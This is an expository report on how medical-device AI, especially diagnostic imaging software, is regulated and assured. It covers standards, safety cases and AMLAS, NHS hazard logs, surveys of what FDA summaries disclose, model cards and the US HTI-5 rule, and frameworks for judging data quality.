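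In 2023, the US standards body AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a machine-learning supplement to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The supplement, AAMI TIR34971 or BS/AAMI 34971, keeps the ISO 14971 process and describes hazards that a maker of conventional software might overlook, such as biased data, drift and excessive trust in the output.

IEC 62304 covers how a maker writes, tests and maintains software. It puts software in class A if a failure cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure. The higher classes need more documentation, so that an auditor can follow a requirement through the design to the code and its test. Tracing code does not reveal what a neural network has learned, so a company could comply fully with IEC 62304 and still sell a network that relies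 on breathing tubes to grade COVID-19. The standard dates from 2006, with an amendment in 2015, and contains no requirements for training a model. ISO/IEC 5338, a 2023 standard for AI systems in general, adds processes for preparing data and for continuous validation, but makers of medical devices have to adapt them.

### Standards for buyers

BS 30440 tries to cover the whole subject in one auditable document, from a product's conception through development, validation and deployment to monitoring. The work began at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. The criteria include clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work and fair outcomes, according to BSI's *Champion safety and ethics*. BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023) explains that auditors can certify products against the clauses and that hospitals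 can demand a certificate before buying. A certificate could spare a small hospital from examining each supplier's development process. It does not replace the CE mark, and the hospital still has to find out how accurate the tool is on its own patients.

NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for, and its evidence standards framework is aimed more directly at purchasing. NICE extended the framework to AI in 2022. It sorts digital tools into three tiers by risk, with diagnostic software in the highest, and sets 21 standards. The maker should show that the tool improves on current care, estimate its effect on budgets, and agree with the buyer how to track performance over time. Device law does not cover cost or value for money, so a tool can satisfy the regulator and still fall short of NICE's standards. NICE does not issue certificates under the framework,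 and following it is voluntary.

### US hospital guidance and the abandoned assurance laboratories

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The Joint Commission (2025) said in announcing their partnership that it would bring good practice in AI to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations. The partners released their first guidance on 17 September 2025. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reports that it recommends written AI policies, validation on local patients and continued monitoring. The guidance also covers privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events, but it is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

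The Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The certificate covers a hospital's governance and does not certify any AI product, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A patient could easily misread it, because a certified hospital may be well governed and still use an inaccurate mammography tool, although good monitoring should eventually expose the problem.

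In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of independent assurance laboratories to test tools before hospitals bought them, but CHAI later scrapped the plan. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, had about 30 laboratories in mind and promised two by the end of 2024. In October 2024, members were still asking who would pay, how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, and how poorer hospitals would get the results.

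The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals turned out to care more about monitoring tools after buying them, and that one wealthy hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI turned to partnerships with companies that sell governance software. The best-known political attack came later, in October 2025, so it cannot explain the collapse. The deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, that they would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

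Accounts differ on whether any laboratory opened. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that CHAI had certified two, a count that may include its new commercial partners. One of those partners, BeeKeeper AI, tests heart-failure algorithms on data from two medical schools, which is close to the original idea. The American Heart Association is building a laboratory for cardiovascular tools with the company Dandelion Health. CHAI had proposed independent testing of any tool a hospital might want to buy, and neither project offers that.

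### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a single argument, based on the collected evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* reports that the nuclear industry used safety cases first, and that British railways, petrochemical plants and armed forces later adopted them. A compliance approach treats a product as safe if its maker followed the right technical standards, whereas a safety case requires the maker to show that it has understood and dealt with the relevant risks, whichever standards it followed.

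The argument in a safety case starts with a top claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* uses a version with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that splits a claim, circles for evidence and rounded rectangles for context, such as the patients covered. A reader can start at any circle and check whether the evidence supports the claim above it.

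### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), sets out the best-known method for building a safety argument for machine learning. It divides the work into six stages that run alongside development, and at each stage the maker fills in a template for part of the argument.

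1. Scoping: The maker starts with the hazards of the whole clinical pathway and decides which safety requirements the network has to meet. It describes the other safeguards, such as an independent reading by a clinician.
2. Safety requirements: The maker turns those requirements into measurable targets, such as a minimum sensitivity. Some must concern robustness, meaning good performance on inputs somewhat different from the training data. Domain experts then review whether a network that met the targets would in fact be safe.
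3. Data: The maker specifies what data would be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. As a warning, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting kidney injury, whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%).
4. Model learning: Developers train candidate networks, compare them on the internal test data and choose one. They keep a log of important decisions, such as where they set the operating threshold and why.
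5. Verification: Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers try the chosen network on data that the developers have never seen. They look for realistic cases in which it might fail.
6. Deployment: The maker connects the network to the other systems and tests the whole in realistic scenarios, possibly in shadow mode. It predicts what errors the network will make, plans a safe response and monitors whether its assumptions still hold.

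If verification shows that a network fails on one make of scanner, the team may have to return to an earlier stage to collect more data or change the requirements. The manufacturer has to supply a figure for acceptable risk at the first stage, because the method does not set one.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that a high overall score may hide poor results on rare conditions, and tells makers to set a safety requirement for drift. It also recommends clearly dividing responsibility between the maker and the hospital, because the maker will not always be on site to notice a decline in performance.

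There is little evidence on how AMLAS works in practice. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) compared it with the practices of two manufacturers, holding three one-hour workshops with each. One makes a tool that helps to read mammograms, and the other makes one that predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both already split their data, set performance targets and tested their models. But they mostly inferred safety from good accuracy figures, whereas under AMLAS they would start from the hazards and work out what figures were needed. Neither had set explicit safety requirements for its data. The manufacturer of the prediction tool also found it "tricky" to get enough extra data for independent verification.

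Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare but needs more detail on monitoring and modification after deployment. The sample was only two companies, and employees of two medical-AI companies co-wrote the paper. The workshops could show that makers found the method reasonable, but not that it makes products safer.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, experimental software that recommends treatment for sepsis. In three of the four hazardous scenarios the researchers defined, the software recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made. The researchers then retrained it with penalties for such decisions, which made it safer without reducing its performance. The study used only recorded cases, and hazardous outputs are easier to define for software that recommends treatment than for a diagnostic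 tool.

### The NHS standards and their hazard logs

England is unusual in requiring safety cases for health software. The standard DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts the product into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in managing digital risks, and produce a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. A maker can reuse one DCB0129 case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own DCB0160 case, because the same software may be riskier in a department with fewer radiologists. The hospital can ask for the maker's report, which the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service considers essential reading because it lists any risk controls the maker has left to the hospital.

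The hazard log is the working document. For a tool that moves head CT scans with suspected bleeding up the queue, one entry might look like this.

| Part of the log | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A scan with a bleed waits too long for a radiologist |
| Cause | The software misses the bleed, and flagged scans overtake it |
| Possible harm | Death or permanent disability after late treatment |
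| Existing controls | A radiologist reads every scan |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 out of 5 |
| Further controls | An alarm sounds if any scan has waited an hour; doctors phone the radiologist about patients who worry them |
| Remaining risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 out of 5 |

The risk ratings are less exact than they look. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2026) finds that people interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in very different ways. If one manufacturer rates the risk before taking the radiologist's reading into account and another rates it afterwards, a hospital cannot compare their hazard logs.

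According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must currently "have regard to" these standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply that also covers IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to apply it only to future versions. The current versions date from 2018, and focus groups in 2025 complained that they lack requirements for AI and are too weakly enforced.

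Compliance with these standards is poor. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Of the digital tools for which organisations supplied assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of tools were fully assured. These figures cover all kinds of digital health technology, from records systems to apps, so the rate for diagnostic AI could be higher or lower. Missing documentation also does not prove that a tool is dangerous or that nobody assessed it.

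A follow-up by the same team suggests that one cause is a shortage of safety officers. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers per trust. Trusts in the original survey used an average of 107 digital tools, or roughly 80 per officer, and many officers also have other duties.

### A short safety case for a head CT tool

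The head CT tool also provides an example of a complete safety argument, using a hypothetical hospital and figures. The top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for prioritising head CT scans from the hospital's emergency department, provided that a radiologist reads every scan.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. The team has found the main hazards and set suitable limits | Workshop with radiologists and emergency doctors; hazard log; a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a maximum wait of one hour |
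| B. The network meets the accuracy limit | A test on scans from three hospitals that supplied no development data, in which it flagged 372 of 400 bleeds |
| C. The test scans resemble the hospital's own | Comparison of patients' ages, scanner models, and types and sizes of bleed |
| D. The tool works safely in the queue | Six weeks in shadow mode; a simulation of waiting times; a test of what happens when the software crashes |
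| E. Staff respond properly to alerts and to their absence | Training records; observation of radiologists and emergency doctors |
| F. The tool stays safe | Monthly comparison of alerts with radiologists' reports; a plan for switching it off |

The evidence for B is only just adequate. The sensitivity is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90.5% to 95.5%, so even the lower end is above the limit. With 100 bleeds instead of 400, the interval would start at 88% and the claim would fail.

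D matters because a missed bleed can wait longer than it would have without the tool. Suppose the department scans 1,000 heads a month, 50 of them with bleeds, and the specificity is 90%. The software moves 46 or 47 scans with bleeds to the front, along with 95 that have none. The three or four bleeds it misses wait behind all of these, and the maximum wait limits how long those patients are delayed. E is easy to neglect. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) argues that templates such as AMLAS do not fully cover how clinicians interact with a diagnostic tool. In this hospital, a doctor might take the lack of an alert as a sign that the scan is normal and stop chasing the report.

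The argument fails at C. The emergency department also treats children, and the scanner sends every head CT to the software, but the maker developed and tested the network only on adults. Children's skulls and brains look different on CT, and their bleeds often have different causes, so the 93% is almost no evidence of how well the network works on children. Specialists call this kind of gap an assurance deficit, which *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) defines as "any knowledge gap that prohibits total or perfect confidence".

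The monthly checks under F could easily miss the problem. If children account for 4% of bleeds and the software finds only half of theirs, overall sensitivity falls from 93% to about 91%, still above the limit. The hospital has to check the software's results for children separately, but it may see only a few childhood bleeds a year.

One way to fix the safety case is to narrow its top claim to adults and block children's scans automatically, using the date of birth stored with each image. The hospital would then need evidence that the block works when the date is missing or wrong, and that staff know children's scans never trigger an alert. The other way is to test the software on children. If sensitivity were about 90%, a confidence interval of plus or minus five percentage points would require scans from about 140 children with bleeds, which probably means collecting them from several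 hospitals. Until someone does that testing, the hospital should keep children's scans away from the tool.

### Confirmation bias in safety cases

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The maker of the CT tool could make a similar mistake by testing only on the adult scans it already has, without checking which other patients are scanned.

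Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument is easier to attack than an unwritten one. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, quote the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that writing a safety case helps to expose hidden assumptions. In the CT example, a careful author would have to state the ages covered, and a reader could then ask about children. But the benefit depends on people doing the thinking. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in assurance templates when given an argument about DeepMind's retinal software as an example. Such programs could save a lot of paperwork, but a manufacturer that relied on them might never examine its own assumptions.

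Another response to this criticism is to make the search for failure part of the method. Leveson herself wants engineers to begin with how a system could cause harm, and engineers already do this in hazard logs. AMLAS adds verification data that is hidden from developers and chosen to test the network "to breaking point". The criticism therefore applies less to a good hazard analysis than to a polished argument written after the product is finished. Certification against a standard has a similar weakness, since a maker can collect documents that satisfy every clause and still ignore a hazard that no clause mentions.

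These replies are convincing only if an independent reviewer reads the case and can reject it. In the NHS, the maker's safety officer oversees its case, the hospital's officer has dozens of other tools to assess, and no central body monitors compliance. Data from live use could partly make up for this weak scrutiny. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems in which monitoring results prompt engineers to revise the safety case when conditions change. In such a system, a run of bleeds missed by the CT tool would lead engineers to reopen sub-claim B or C, provided the hospital had recorded the misses and sorted them by age.

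## What public documents disclose about authorised tools

A hospital considering buying a diagnostic tool usually cannot see the evidence the maker gave the regulator, so it has to start with what the maker and regulator have published. Researchers have read these documents for hundreds of products at a time, mostly in the United States, and found that most omit basic facts such as the number of test cases or the number of hospitals that supplied them.

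### From the technical file to the public summary

The fullest account of a device is its technical file, which for the chest X-ray software would contain the design, risk analysis, test protocols and complete results. In the EU, the notified body reads the file and must keep it confidential. The nearest US equivalent is the 510(k) submission. Anyone can request a copy from the FDA after clearance, but the agency first removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. This redaction takes time and may remove the details a buyer wants.

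The FDA also publishes a summary written by the maker for most clearances. The summary must describe the device, state its intended use, compare it with its predicate and outline any tests that support the claim of equivalence. A maker can skip the summary by promising to send safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. For a De Novo device such as IDx-DR, FDA staff write the summary and tend to describe the tests in more depth.

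European law requires less disclosure. Under the MDR, only implants and class III devices need a public summary of safety and clinical performance, so makers of X-ray software in class IIa or IIb need not publish one. The IVDR requires a public summary for classes C and D, which should include most software for detecting cancer on tissue slides. These summaries belong in EUDAMED, the European Commission's database of medical devices. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a survey of products that find and measure lung nodules, describes the database as not yet filled. The survey also describes it as lacking details of what products do and how their makers validated them, a gap that will remain when the database is full.

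Buyers also receive instructions for use, which set out the tool's intended use, performance and known limits. These can be more informative than a public summary, but some makers share them only with customers.

### Model cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. The best-known version in US healthcare is the Applied Model Card from CHAI, the coalition that gave up its plan for assurance laboratories. The table lists the card's fields, with invented entries for the head CT tool from the safety case.

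| Part of the card | What the maker fills in | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, developer, contact, version, release date, availability, regulatory status | Version 2.1, cleared for triage |
| Summary | Plain description and keywords | Moves scans with suspected bleeding up the queue |
| Uses and directions | Intended use and workflow, users, target patients, uses to avoid | Adults in emergency departments; do not use on children |
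| Warnings | Known risks, limits and biases; level of clinical risk | A missed bleed may wait behind false alerts |
| System facts | Output, type of model, input data, development data, steps against bias, maintenance | Trained on 40,000 scans from six hospitals |
| Transparency | Who paid, third parties involved, people consulted | Maker paid; four radiologists advised |
| Key metrics | Results on usefulness, fairness and safety, each with its goal, type of test, test data and interpretation | Sensitivity 93% on 400 bleeds from three outside hospitals |
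| Resources | Papers, trials, reimbursement, patient consent | No published papers |

The metrics section is the most useful, because it puts each figure next to a description of the data behind it. However, the maker chooses the metrics, so it could enter an excellent AUC and leave out the sensitivity at the threshold hospitals will use, and the card would still look complete. The template also sets no minimum performance. The field for uses to avoid would help with the gap in the safety case only if the maker had noticed that hospitals also scan children.

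### Checklists for research papers

Journals have their own documents listing what researchers should include when they write up a study of an AI tool, and four of these are relevant to diagnostic software.

- **STARD-AI** (2025) applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its 40 items include where the data came from, how the researchers divided them between training and testing, and what reference standard they used.
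- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) has 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, such as one that estimates the probability that a lung nodule is cancer.
- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) is for small, early studies in live care. Researchers should describe how clinicians used the tool, what training they had and what errors occurred.
- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, among them the software version and the handling of poor-quality images.

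A checklist improves the description of a study but not the study itself. Researchers who tested a tool on only 40 scans from their own hospital can satisfy every item of STARD-AI by reporting that they did so. The surveys of FDA devices also found that many products have no public study report to which a checklist could be applied.

### What the FDA summaries contain

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the decision summaries of 691 devices that the FDA put on its AI list between September 1995 and July 2023. Six team members extracted the data with a common codebook and settled disagreements by discussion. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices, up to August 2024. They recorded whether the documents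 on the FDA's website mentioned a clinical performance study and, if so, its design, size and results. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers only the 168 devices authorised in 2024, so it best reflects recent practice.

The table gives shares of all devices in each sample. Some figures differ from those in the papers because the papers often leave out devices without a study. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

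| What the documents disclose | Lin and colleagues, 691 devices | Windecker and colleagues, 903 devices | Devices authorised in 2024, 168 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% | – | – |
| Number of sites | 18.4% | – | – |
| Prospective data or study | 7.7% | 5.9% | – |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% | 20.3% | – |
| Racial or ethnic make-up | 4.5% | – | 15.5% |
| Sex | 7.1% (results by sex) | 16.1% (data on subgroups) | 43.5% (any data) |
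| Change control plan (PCCP) | – | – | 16.7% |

The figures in the row on sex depend heavily on how each study coded disclosure. A maker that writes "52% of patients were women" has disclosed data on sex, but a buyer still cannot tell whether the tool works equally well for women and men. Lin and colleagues counted only summaries that reported performance separately for women and men, and found 49. The 7.1% and 43.5% figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show that disclosure grew sixfold.

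The comparison is better for race and ethnicity. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) found data on them for 3.6% of 692 devices authorised up to 2023, close to Lin's 4.5%. The 15.5% for 2024 therefore probably reflects real improvement, though it is still low. The FDA's draft guidance asks for these data but came out too late to have influenced the 2024 figure.

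Where makers reported the size of their study, the median was 300 patients or cases, with a range of 5 to 374,160. If half of a 300-case sample had the disease, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. If a fifth had it, the margin would be nearly eight. These margins are tolerable for a tool's overall results, but a sample of this size is generally too small for reliable results by age, sex or scanner. Makers reported the number of sites for 127 devices, and the median was four.

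Older work suggests that these numbers have barely changed. In a 2021 survey of 130 devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020, Eric Wu and colleagues found a sample size for 55% and the number of sites for 32%. The median sample size was also 300. Lin and colleagues, however, found that 19.3% of summaries from 2021 onwards included an analysis of demographic bias, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. The share of devices with a peer-reviewed paper fell from 43.7% to 31.9%, though researchers had less time to write about the newer devices. Over the whole period, 60.6% of devices had no such paper.

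Prospective testing is rare in both large surveys. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 55.9%. Of these studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The last two groups cover 5.9% of all devices surveyed. That figure is a minimum, because the documents did not give the design of the remaining 259 studies, some of which may have been prospective.

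These percentages need some caution because the FDA's list mixes different kinds of device. About a quarter of the devices in the larger survey combine software with hardware. The list includes PET scanners whose AI sharpens the image, and a missing sensitivity figure is not a failing for these. Disclosure may be better among products that look for disease. Lin and colleagues also made two small errors. They put all 691 devices in class II, including three that went through premarket approval, and their abstract gives 385 devices without a sample size, while their results give 368. Neither error changes the overall picture, but the method is not precise enough to justify reporting percentages to decimal places.

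### Children and monitoring plans

Makers often do not disclose whether a tool is suitable for children. A 2025 review found this unclear for 41% of authorised devices. Among the devices authorised in 2024, 17.9% had an indication that included children. If the summary for a head CT tool refers only to "patients", a hospital cannot tell whether the maker tested it on children and found that it worked, or did not consider them.

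Muralidharan and colleagues found that in 9.0% of the 692 cases, the FDA's documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats this widely cited figure as the share of FDA-registered AI tools that include a post-deployment surveillance plan, which is a broader category. A maker can have a monitoring plan without running a prospective study, and it does not have to include the plan in a 510(k) summary. Every maker is also legally required to report adverse events. The figure therefore means that for most tools a buyer cannot learn from the FDA's documents whether anyone will measure accuracy after the sale, not that 91% of tools go unmonitored.

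The change control plans in 16.7% of the 2024 summaries do not fill this gap, because they cover only updates. A maker that never updates its network does not need such a plan.

### European products

Nobody can repeat these surveys in Europe, because there is no official public list of AI devices with a CE mark and most of these devices have no public summary. Researchers have instead used published papers and what the makers choose to disclose.

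In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed papers up to March 2023 on 173 CE-marked products from the Health AI Register, a public website. They sorted the papers on a scale that runs from technical quality and diagnostic accuracy through clinical decisions and patient outcomes to effects on society. They found at least one paper for 66% of the products, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. The share of products with evidence beyond diagnostic accuracy rose from 18% to 31%. But only 16% of the papers described prospective studies, no better than the 19% in 2020.

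Jana Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the makers' public documentation for 14 class IIb radiology products against 55 questions about matters such as training data, ethical issues and limits on use. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Fourteen products are too few to represent the market, and the scores depend on how the researchers chose and weighted their questions. The gaps in information about training data are harder to dismiss, because a hospital needs that information to judge whether its patients resemble the ones the network learned from.

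Even a product's functions can be hard to establish. For *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, the researchers had to ask the makers what their software did. When a maker did not reply, the researchers used public sources, which they warn may be incomplete or "commercially framed".

### Missing figures and false ones

A figure missing from a public summary may still be in the regulator's file. The special controls for detection software require the maker to submit detailed test results, so if the summary of such a product has no sensitivity figure, the maker probably left it out of the summary. The surveys measure what outsiders can check rather than how much testing took place, and newspapers often confuse the two in headlines about "untested" AI.

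Even an explicit statement that no study took place does not prove that a device's accuracy went untested. Windecker and colleagues found such a statement for 218 devices, or 24.1%. But makers sometimes describe a test on stored images as software testing or bench testing, and then write that no clinical study was necessary, so some of the 218 may have gone through a sound test of accuracy. Checking this would require comparing a sample of the summaries with the confidential submissions, which the FDA could do but outside researchers mostly cannot.

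The opposite mistake is to trust a document because it is complete. Makers write their own 510(k) summaries and model cards, and nobody repeats the tests before publication. California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter to the federal health department, mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. A model card containing such claims would still get full marks in a survey that counts completed fields.

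Disclosure is still useful even if a published figure is false, because a hospital can test the figure and complain if its own results are much worse.

### The end of the US model-card rule

Since January 2025, US federal rules have required something close to a model card for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, in certified electronic record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Developers have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for these tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the funder, intended patients, training data, known risks, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

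The rule never covered most of the products in this field, because companies that sell tools such as chest X-ray software to hospitals are not usually developers of certified record software. But it was the only broad federal requirement for model cards in healthcare, and it gave makers a reason to adopt templates such as CHAI's.

In December 2025, ONC proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and to cut the model-card duties from another. According to the California Department of Justice's summary, ONC gave four reasons: clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, the expected savings had not appeared, other technology companies in healthcare faced no such duty, and removal would encourage innovation. ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one of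 the cards' attributes.

California replied by letter that hospitals do want the information. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals had told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased and could not see how the models worked. California also cited a CHAI survey with more than 150 responses, in which about 90% rated transparency as important, and noted that 36 health systems use CHAI's cards. It argued that ONC should improve the cards if they were hard to use.

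The two sides were partly talking about different readers. ONC is probably right that a doctor on a night shift does not study training data, and a survey in which people call transparency important does not show that they read the cards. But some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee tools, and ONC's argument about clinicians does not address that point. These staff might read a card only once, before a purchase worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but that reading could matter more than many readings by clinicians at the bedside.

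ONC released the final rule, known as HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removes 14 criteria instead of 34. However, the rule removes the model-card duties completely. Pennic (2026) lists the deleted paragraphs in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, including the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so the cost of the cards can't be inferred from it. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms without mentioning the cards.

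According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. The old duties formally apply until then. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its purchase contract, as buyers of separate imaging software already do. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the maker offers.

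## How data quality is specified and checked

A hospital that gets a full description of a tool's data must still decide whether the data are good enough to support the maker's claims. That depends on how accurate the labels are, how closely the patients resemble those in the intended use, and how separate the test cases are from the training cases. Faults in the test data are worse than faults in the training data, because they can make a poor tool look excellent, whereas a sound test will expose a tool that is poor because of its training data. An auditor, such as a reviewer at a notified body, therefore needs access to the images, labels and patient identifiers as well as the maker's summary.

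### METRIC and Metric Hub

Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, reviewed 120 papers and found 461 different terms for aspects of data quality. They sorted these into five clusters containing 15 dimensions, many with subdimensions. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, rearranged them into a flat list of 26 dimensions and proposed ways to measure 14. The last column of the table below gives one possible check for each cluster, using the chest X-ray software as the example.

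| Cluster | Measurable dimensions | Other dimensions | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Accuracy, noisy labels, completeness | Carelessness, source credibility, traceability, data poisoning | Two radiologists label the same 200 X-rays independently |
| Timeliness | Currency | Age | Count the labels that predate the current diagnostic criteria |
| Representativeness | Variety, dataset size, granularity, class balance | Coverage | Compare ages, sexes and X-ray machines with those at the hospitals that will use the tool |
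| Informativeness | Uniqueness, informative missingness, feature importance | Understandability, conciseness, task relevance | Search for images that appear twice |
| Consistency | Homogeneity, distribution drift, syntactic consistency | Compliance, semantic consistency, plausibility | See whether simple image statistics reveal which hospital an X-ray came from |

Metric Hub is also a website, with 60 metrics and a short card for each that gives the formula, the range of values and the common mistakes. Decision trees help users choose a metric. The first branch in the tree for noisy labels depends on how many people labelled the data, and no metric is available if only one person did.

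Becker and colleagues tried the method on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart tracings. They measured sex balance with a Hill number, calculated here as 1 / Σ*p*², where *p* is each group's share. Equal numbers of men and women give 2. When the team drew a subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women, the number fell to 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47. They could not measure label noise because most tracings had a single annotator. An auditor who looked only at the scores could easily misread the age range, which came out as 298 years because the dataset lists everyone over 99 as 300 to protect their privacy.

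A duplicate record is a fault in almost any dataset, but whether a Hill number is acceptable depends on what the dataset is for. A Hill number near 1 for sex would be alarming in a set of chest X-rays but appropriate in a set of screening mammograms. Whether noise is a fault also depends on the use. Schwabe and colleagues point out that a network trained only on clean images may do badly in a clinic whose images are noisier. Extra cases of a rare disease help a network learn, but in a test set they inflate the PPV. METRIC is meant for judging data against a known purpose, so it cannot certify a dataset as good for every use.

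### STANDING Together and VIDS

Most of these checks are impossible if nobody recorded where the data came from. The international project STANDING Together tries to prevent this. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for dataset builders, who should describe how they selected patients, which groups are included, which are absent and why, how much data is missing, and who assigned the labels. The other 11 are for those who use the data. Before testing, a developer should name the groups most at risk of worse results, then report performance for each with its uncertainty. The developer should also look for performance gaps in groups not named in advance.

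The recommendations set no minimum share of the data for any group. They also do not specify which characteristics matter, because a characteristic such as caste may affect health in one country and be irrelevant in another. This flexibility is sensible for an international document, but it means an auditor can check whether a developer considered these questions, not whether the developer's answers were right.

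Few builders of health datasets document them in a standard format. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, broke the 18 recommendations for builders into 51 pieces of information and compared them with five existing templates. The most complete template, Healthsheet, covers 29. Thirteen, including a description of bias that labelling may have introduced, are in none of the templates. The team found 254 datasets of all kinds documented with one of the templates, but only 18 uses for health data. They searched public sources, so the counts may leave out companies' private documents.

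*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) takes a narrower approach, defining a folder layout for imaging datasets and 21 rules that a small program checks in seconds. Ten rules cover the files and images, five the annotations, three the quality documents, two the division into training and test sets, and one the change log. The record for each annotation has fields for who made it, their credentials, the software, the date, the time spent and who reviewed it. To pass, a record needs only the annotator's name or ID and either the date or the software.

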